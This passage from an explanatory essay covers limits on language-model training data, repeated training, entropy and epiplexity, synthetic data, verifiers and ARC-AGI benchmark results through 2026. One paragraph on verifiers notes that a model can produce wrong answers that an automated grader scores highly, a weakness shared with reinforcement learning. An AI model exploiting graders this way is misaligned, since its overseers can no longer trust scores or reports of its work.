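*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3, an open model from late 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 5% of the estimated stock.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold, because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because models can train on the same text more than once. The stock therefore depends on filtering and training methods as well as how much people write. The estimate also leaves out private messages, images and video.

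Even so, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing used for pretraining quadruples. Developers who had used all the text could still add parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that doing so could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the gains levelled off. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the gains level off because adding parameters cannot remove the data penalty, which is about 0.04 nats per token at 300 trillion tokens.

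### Reading the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

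From these runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

equivalent fresh text = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−r/15))]

Here U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, 16 passes to 10.5 times as much, and 100 passes to 16 times as much, which is the maximum.

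Under this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often memorizes it and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the usual scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to r · N/U, where r is the number of repeats and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token.

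They tested the more detailed version by training the models that different formulas predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, a formula that treats repeated text as new gave 700 million parameters and ten passes through the data. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model needed about 0.2 fewer bits per token than the other.

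Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text gave the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was approximately

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all the tokens in training, including repeats. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

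These results also help explain why researchers disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the amount of unique text stayed the same, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. A developer who has run out of new text has a fixed amount to train on, and so can make fewer useful passes over it with each larger model.

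Models did much worse when Chai and Xiong repeated one section many times before moving to the next, even though the total number of repeats was the same. Repetition also harmed performance more when the text was easier to predict.

### Better training on a fixed amount of text

Several groups have asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Performance improved steadily with size again when they greatly increased weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

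Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination, even with unlimited computing. A single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the improvement from averaging, though it was much smaller than the eight combined.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a training task in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden at random. This makes it harder to rely on memorized passages. They estimated that, on top of strong weight decay, the task helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

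Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that how many passes over the same data are useful depends heavily on batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which seems to delay memorization. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Min raised it to 32 by also rearranging the documents before each pass and changing how the model handled its vocabulary. Together, these adjustments lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.95 nats per token.

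Training with small batches is slow because each change to the parameters has to wait for the one before. Min extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model might need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss on 10 trillion tokens. Adding processors would only partly help, so training time could become the limit before the supply of text does.

All of these experiments used small amounts of text. The largest pool in Min's study was 3 billion tokens, a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimated stock, so we can't assume that a fivefold gain would carry over. The experiments do show that a model can stop improving on a body of text before it has learned all the structure there, and that a better training method can find more.

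### Estimating the irreducible loss

Measuring the irreducible loss directly would require the true probability of every possible continuation of a text, which nobody knows. Researchers instead estimate it by fitting a scaling law to models they have trained and calculating the value that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this value, E, at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the estimate by fitting the same formula to data they reconstructed from a graph in the original paper, and got 1.82. They also found that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

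The difference of 0.13 looks small beside the total loss, but it is large beside the part that scaling can still remove. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the first fit gives an excess loss of

406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 0.25 nats per token

The table compares this with the later fit.

| Nats per token | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
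| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Removed by ten times as much data | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The two fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla. But under the second, scaling has about a third less loss left to remove, and a tenfold increase in data removes about half as many nats as under the first. A steeper curve with a higher floor can pass through nearly the same measurements as a shallower curve with a lower floor, so we can't tell which fit is right from models that are still far from the floor.

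The fitted floor also depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that each of their methods could reach on 200 million tokens. The limit was 3.43 for ever larger single models and 3.34 for ever larger groups of 300-million-parameter models, which better settings lowered to 3.27. Averaging three such models beat the limit for a single model of any size. These limits include a penalty for the shortage of text, so they aren't estimates of the entropy of language. But they show that a curve can level off because of the method while the text still contains something to learn.

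The formula itself may also be wrong. It has separate penalties for model size and data, so doubling the text should reduce the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues found that with small, fixed data sets, having less text hurt larger models more. A formula that allowed the two penalties to interact fitted their results better. If the real curve has a different shape at larger scales too, the constant E may not represent the entropy.

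Another approach is to measure how well the best models compress new text, since their average code length can't be below the entropy. Badger and Neligeorge report 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, on excerpts from a varied collection called the Pile. At four bytes per token, Hoffmann and colleagues' floor would be about 0.61 bits per byte. The newer models' figures are lower, but they don't contradict that estimate, because the texts and tokenizers differ. A floor estimated on one collection can't be applied to another, since some kinds of text, such as mathematics and code, are more predictable than ordinary web pages.

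Badger and Neligeorge tried to reduce the compute needed to estimate entropy by adding a second network that reads the whole passage and gives the predictor a short summary, whose bits they count as part of the code. Their models learned to compress more quickly than ordinary language models that use similar compute, but the resulting estimate is still only an upper bound on the entropy. They also proved that a model generalizes worse, in a specific sense, if training pushes its loss below the entropy of the training text. Such a model must have memorized choices that nothing in the context determined, as happens after too many passes over the same text.

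### A power law that ends

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens when the data contain only a finite amount of structure. In their model, each example is a combination of M hidden features, and the learner predicts a label that depends on them. Some features vary a lot between examples and others hardly at all. The i-th largest variance is proportional to i^−(1+α), so the list of variances, called the spectrum, follows a power law.

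A learner with N parameters and T examples can pick out roughly as many features as the smaller of those two numbers, starting with the strongest. The features it misses cause its error, which is proportional to the smaller number raised to the power −α, as in the quantization model. Adding parameters or examples therefore helps only when they are the scarcer of the two.

The power law ends when both numbers reach M. No features are left to find, so the error stays at the level the features can't explain, as in Hutter's model with finitely many features. The following table shows approximate errors above that level when α is 0.5, for a spectrum with a million features and for an infinite one.

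| Features learned | Error with a million features | Error with an endless spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0020 |

A researcher who had measured only the first two rows could easily mistake the finite spectrum for an infinite one. A long, smooth scaling curve is therefore weak evidence about how far the trend will continue.

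The number of features also depends on the learner. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a method that only adds up weighted pixels has at most 3,072 features. A neural network can combine pixels nonlinearly, which gives it many more. Maloney and colleagues show that these combinations extend the power law beyond the number of raw inputs. We can't tell from their model how large M is for human language. The model is also much simpler than a real network, which learns its features during training instead of using random ones.

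### Structure for a learner with limited computing

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both ignore how much computing it takes to find a pattern. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure that takes this into account. It considers only programs that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. Among these, it selects the program P that minimizes

length of P + expected code length of the data under P

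This is the two-part code of the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The length of the first part, the selected program, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing can use. The length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to the learner.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the very short one that gives each outcome a probability of one half. A string that repeats "01" has little of either. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 1,000-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 1,000 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. For a learner with limited time, the output's entropy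 is close to a million bits, but its epiplexity is tiny because the learner can't find any of the structure.

Nobody can search every program that runs within a time limit, so the measure has to be estimated with neural networks. The quick method, from the previous section, adds up the training loss above its final value. A more rigorous method describes the trained network through the examples used to train it. A teacher network generates examples, and a student network trains on them. Each example is encoded for someone who knows only the student's predictions, which takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. Together, the encoded examples describe the student explicitly, without recording the random details of the original data. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimates are usually several times larger, but in the paper's experiments the two methods ranked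 data sets similarly.

### How computation can add structure

Classical information theory seems to rule out learning anything new from processed data. If a deterministic program f turns data X into new data f(X), then

entropy of f(X) ≤ entropy of X

When a program f transforms data X, the Kolmogorov complexity of the result, f(X), exceeds that of X by at most the length of f, plus a constant. By the data processing inequality, f(X) also can't contain more information about any fact W than X does. Synthetic data, which a program or another model generates, would then seem useless to anyone who already has the original data and the program.

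These theorems are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. If that observer knows the rules of chess, it gains nothing from a list of the best moves in a million positions, because it could work them all out. A person or a neural network can't, so the list gives them structure that they lacked the computing power to derive from the rules. This is true even though computing the list created no information in Shannon's sense.

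Experiments with cellular automata show that different computations create very different amounts of structure. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules, and specifying one takes 8 bits. The networks took a random row of 64 cells as input and predicted the row after 48 steps.

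| Rule | Behavior | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and easy to reverse | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable patterns | Medium | High |

The network soon learned everything it could about rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, it kept improving with more compute. The programs that generate the three datasets are equally short, so program length is a poor predictor of how much a limited learner can learn from the data.

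Predicting data can also require more than generating it did. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader trying to predict the name has to reason from the clues to the culprit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tests this with rule 30, run for four steps on a row of 32 cells. The network saw the starting row with a few cells hidden and had to predict the result one cell at a time. To predict as well as possible, it had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen, although the generator only ran the rule forward. Epiplexity rose when a few cells were hidden, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so the extra structure soon required too much computation to learn.

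In a less extreme version, the data came from a table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol. When networks could see only part of the table, they learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, a skill that generating the data did not require.

More computing doesn't always increase the structure a learner finds. On rule 54, a network that predicted the final row directly learned more and more complicated shortcuts as its computing budget grew. Another network, which worked through the intermediate rows one at a time, did worse on small budgets but suddenly did better above a certain budget, probably because it had learned the simple rule. The best description of the data then became shorter, and epiplexity fell. The same might in principle happen with human text if someone could simulate the physical processes behind it, but no real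 computer could do that.

### Structure in chess, text and images

Epiplexity is useful for scaling only if the structure a model finds helps it with other tasks. A test with chess games gives some evidence that this structure can help. One set of models read each game as a list of moves followed by the final position. Another read the final position first and then predicted the moves that led to it. The second order is harder, so those models had a higher loss, but they also had higher epiplexity.

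After further training, both groups did about equally well at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but the models that had learned the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead. Those models had compressed their data worse, yet they had learned more that transferred to another task. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so a model could learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task people care about.

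The same measurements may explain why text is so useful to developers. Among samples of equal length, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less, and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail such as exact pixel values. Epiplexity was also highest for language in an estimate for a trillion tokens of each kind of data, based on published scaling laws. Images and video could therefore provide a huge number of training tokens, but with much less structure per token than text.

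For data that follow the usual scaling law, the quick method gives a formula for the epiplexity of D tokens when computing is unlimited:

epiplexity = b/(1 − b) · B · D^(1−b)

B and b are the constants in the data penalty, and the result is in nats. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 13 gigabytes of structure and more than 300 gigabytes of unpredictable information. The 2024 fit gives about 9 gigabytes for the structure. Ten times as much text contains only about five times as much structure, because much of what a model could learn from the new text is already in the old.

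These figures are probably too high. The quick method counts every bit lost to slow learning as structure, and judging by the earlier comparison with storage capacity, small models probably can't hold most of those bits. If networks learn a data set inefficiently, the method would overstate how much structure it contains.

### Training on generated data

Self-play is the clearest case of a system gaining ability from generated data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take little space to write down, but AlphaZero's trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. That knowledge follows from the rules, so self-play doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

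Data from simple programs can also help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on cellular automata and then on other tasks. Complex rules of the same class as rule 54 helped most, while regular and chaotic ones helped less. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs and found only slight gains on algorithmic tasks, so endless computed data doesn't by itself produce broad ability. The epiplexity results suggest choosing computations that are hard to reverse but not so chaotic that a network learns nothing. For example, adding a copy of a text with every word spelled backwards would double the data but add almost no structure.

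The evidence is more mixed for ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Kim and colleagues found that a model could improve by imitating another model of the same size and design. The imitation added no new facts, so the gain must have come from using the original text better.

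Repeatedly training models on each other's output can also make them worse. Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and each new model trains only on 1,000 sentences from the previous one. The sample has a 37% chance of not mentioning the fact. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Rare material disappears first, and later models produce increasingly uniform text.

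Keeping the original data largely prevents this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple model in which each generation adds random error to the next. If new data replace old data, ten generations produce ten times the error of the first. If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, the n-th generation contributes only 1/n² as much error as the first. The total is then at most

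1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many generations follow. Developers who add synthetic data to human text are closer to the second case. This removes the runaway loss, but it doesn't make the generated text useful.

A verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, can make a model's own output useful for training. A programmer can run code against tests, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a model can make many attempts and train only on those that pass. In the next table, the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones.

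| Share of attempts that are right | Attempts per right answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |

An imperfect verifier can turn a model that is usually wrong into a source of mostly correct training data. On harder problems the same verifier isn't good enough, because the model gives so many wrong answers that the small fraction accepted by mistake outnumber the right ones. A perfect verifier would prevent those mistakes, but the model might still need a thousand attempts to find one correct answer, and some problems it would never solve. Filtering also favors easy problems. Given the same number of attempts, a problem the model solves half the time produces 50 times as many accepted solutions as one it solves 1% of the time.

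If a model gets a right answer once in a thousand attempts, a checker that picks it out supplies about 10 bits, measured as code length, that the model's predictions lacked. A proof checker gets those bits by computing, so it can reveal consequences of what people already know but can't supply facts missing from the data. For example, a model that has never read a mountain's height can write a million sentences about the mountain without getting closer to the answer. An experiment or measurement can supply such facts because it brings in new information from the world, though usually far more slowly than a computer can check a proof.

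Many kinds of writing and judgment are hard to check automatically. Developers can ask another model to grade the answers, but if both models learned from the same text, they may make the same mistakes. Generating more answers then makes it easier to find a wrong one that the grader scores highly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has the same weakness. Generated data are therefore most promising where answers are hard to find but easy to check.

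## What tests on novel tasks have shown

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve problems that nobody has practiced. Language models failed it for years. By late 2026 the best of them had passed all three versions, but researchers still disagree about why.

### How a puzzle works

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows about three pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the outputs, the area inside each loop is yellow and everything else is unchanged. The solver has to infer this rule and apply it to a new grid that may be larger, without filling shapes that have a gap in their outline.

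ARC puzzles come with no instructions. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. There are 10^100 ways to color a 10-by-10 grid with ten colors, so guessing doesn't work. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private evaluation puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them.

Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule so that practice would help little. One puzzle might require filling loops, another counting shapes or continuing a pattern behind an obstacle. The rules rely only on the innate knowledge that he thinks all people share. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps its test puzzles secret. It tests competition entries on a fully private set and commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because it has to send those puzzles to the companies' servers.

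Secrecy stops a model from memorizing the answers. It doesn't stop developers from generating thousands of similar puzzles and training a model on them.

### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 50 times as much computing as training GPT-3. Years before GPT-4o, simple programs that tried many combinations of operations had solved up to half of the puzzles. These results were Chollet's best evidence that scaling up pretraining doesn't enable models to handle new problems.

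In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing. Each doubling of computing added only about 1.6 percentage points on average.

ARC Prize now estimates the cost at about $27 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. It based these estimates on the prices of other models because the version of o3 that OpenAI later released was different from the preview. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. The current estimate for that run is much lower than the tens of thousands of dollars that Chollet cited in criticizing o3. Even the smaller run cost more than paying a person, which ARC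 Prize could do for about $5 per puzzle.

Chollet argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results. In his view, o3 in effect wrote a new program for each puzzle, but it differed from the program synthesis he had proposed in two ways. Its programs were instructions in ordinary language, so it couldn't run them to check whether they worked. He also thought it depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labeled.

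OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which made it hard to compare fairly with earlier models. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training helped. The Decoder reported that the version OpenAI released in 2025 scored only 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. ARC-AGI-1 was also becoming a weaker test, because a combination of inexpensive competition programs could already solve 81% of the private puzzles.

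### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The organization tested each puzzle on two to ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. Some untrained people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

Scores fell back to near zero on the new puzzles. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* lists 0% for GPT-4.5, a very large model without o3's extended reasoning, and an estimated 4% for o3 at low effort. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* described "common and complete failure" among reasoning systems from every major lab and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas, but scores passed 90% just over a year later.

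| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

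The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. NVARC's score is for the fully private set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Competition entries also had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each.

ARC Prize attributed much of the progress in 2025 to refinement, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. Poetiq's system does this with an existing language model. The method is effective because each puzzle includes example inputs and outputs, and a proposed rule that fails to reproduce those outputs must be wrong.

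### ARC-AGI-3 and its games

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal, the rules and the controls by experimenting. The set has 135 games, and people with no instructions solved all of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

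Scores depend on how many actions the player needs:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 20 actions, an AI system that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. A system that needs 10 still scores 100%. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. Thinking does not lower the score, since only actions that change the game count.

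ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had taken five times as many actions as a human. A system that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest among the models The Decoder lists, at 0.37%, so the models were mostly failing to finish levels. Newer models did little better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

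The Decoder reported that the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead uses the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. Under either definition, many people would score below 100%. Someone who needed one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44%.

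### Two ways of running the same model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the model the current screen, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much information the model keeps between actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue working from it. Neither harness provides instructions on how to play.

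In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed the increase to retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said general settings were fair if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the benchmark. He still objected to harnesses that included knowledge of the benchmark.

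An experiment with Duke University shows why he objected. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help.

ARC Prize published results for both harnesses on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The figures below are scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of the whole run.

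| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, and on that basis the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

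With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. This suggests that with the Standard harness, Astra often worked out how a game behaved and then lost part of what it had learned. The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model can summarize its own experience. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness, and now reports results for both setups.

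Five later models from three companies have scored above 96%, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November 2026. ARC Prize's Results page doesn't list the harness for these scores. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

### Small systems built on compression or recursion

Some researchers have taken the opposite approach and built very small systems for the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes the one most directly related to compression, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague. CompressARC has about 76,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has more than two million times as many.

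CompressARC starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and tries to find a short description of the puzzle, which can reveal its rule. Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs, each a 10-by-10 grid in ten colors. Recording them cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits. Someone who already has the inputs could reconstruct the outputs from the rule "fill closed loops with yellow", which might take only 100 bits to state. Unlike a copy of the three outputs, the rule also gives an answer for a fourth input grid.

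The network learns to reproduce the known grids from a small amount of stored information, without writing out a rule in words. Training reduces the estimated number of bits needed to store that information and correct the network's errors. The answer isn't part of the data, so the network fills it in using the description it has found. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

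CompressARC solved about 34% of the public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 20% of the harder evaluation puzzles. Both scores are higher than GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1, although ARC Prize measured that on different puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC reached about 4%, according to ARC Prize.

This result supports the idea that compressing data can lead a system to a rule that works on new cases. CompressARC learned nothing from other puzzles or from text, so practice can't explain its success. For the same reason, the result doesn't support the claim that more data and parameters increase ability. CompressARC does have some prior knowledge, because its designers built assumptions into the network, for example that a rule should usually work the same way if two colors are swapped. Its low score on ARC-AGI-2 shows that compressing a single puzzle with a small network isn't enough for harder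 rules.

Sébastien Ferré's MADIL (2025) applies the minimum description length principle without a neural network. It breaks grids into patterns and looks for the combination that describes the examples in the fewest bits. People can read the resulting model, but MADIL scored only 7% in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. Such a search can find a rule only if its designers supplied patterns that can express it.

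The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million parameters and relies on repetition instead of compression. The network keeps a draft answer and working notes, both as lists of numbers. It repeatedly updates the notes and uses them to improve the answer, and during training it receives a correction after each round. Because every round uses the same parameters, a small network can carry out a long calculation. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

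The Tiny Recursive Model depends on practice with this type of puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on many recolored and rotated copies of puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles. It can't converse or write code, and it needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. Its score is therefore evidence that repeated refinement can replace many parameters on a narrow task.

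A third project, SOAR, combines a language model with a search for programs. The model writes programs, the system selects and modifies the promising ones, and the model then trains on the record of that search. SOAR solved up to 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without a programming language designed for them.

The small systems did much better than early language models on ARC-AGI-1, but far worse than the large models of 2026 on ARC-AGI-2. Their results are strong evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed for reasons other than a shortage of parameters, though they don't show that a small system can match the newer models on harder puzzles.

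### Whether the models can handle novelty

People who favor scaling can argue that large models now solve new problems in the way Chollet said they would not. ARC Prize had kept the test games secret, so Astra couldn't have memorized the solutions. Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

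Astra's notes give some indication of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game, with codes for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the moves still to make. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles the exact, reusable models that Chollet thought deep learning couldn't build on its own. It is also compression in Hutter's sense, because the model replaces a long record of screens and actions with a short description that predicts the next screen.

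The opposing view is that developers achieved these scores through search, training aimed at the benchmark and synthetic puzzles. There is evidence for all three. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles, and its score rose with more samples. NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize also noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colors in its reasoning although the prompt contained only numbers, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

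Scores fall with each new version of ARC-AGI, which also suggests that part of the skill is specific to a format. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same two tests. A person who could solve the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 could usually make some progress in the games in ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of the gap, since GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

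Search at test time is a weaker objection than training on similar puzzles, because Chollet counts adapting at test time as part of intelligence. Astra also did nearly as well on the games with no reasoning effort as with the maximum, so long deliberation before each move can't explain most of its success.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. If a developer generates thousands of games and trains a model on them, the secret games will be less novel to that model than they are to a person. In Chollet's formula, that practice is part of the model's priors, but the number of actions it takes measures only its experience in the game being played. ARC Prize can't measure the earlier practice without knowing what developers trained their models on.

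Hidden games limit how much a model can gain from narrow preparation. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported that one entrant in the open-source competition for ARC-AGI-3 had found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to results on the hidden ones. A model that scores close to 100% on the hidden games must therefore have learned something that works beyond the public examples. It remains unclear how different from these games a problem could be before the model failed.

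The scores up to GPT-4.5 support Chollet's claim that larger pretrained models would still fail on new puzzles. Later results count against his claim that systems based on language models couldn't build new programs as needed, and he accepted this for o3. Size alone explains little of the change. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters according to its name, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in August 2026, while GPT-3 scored 0% with 175 billion. The newer model had much better training and worked on problems differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

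### Cost and comparisons with people

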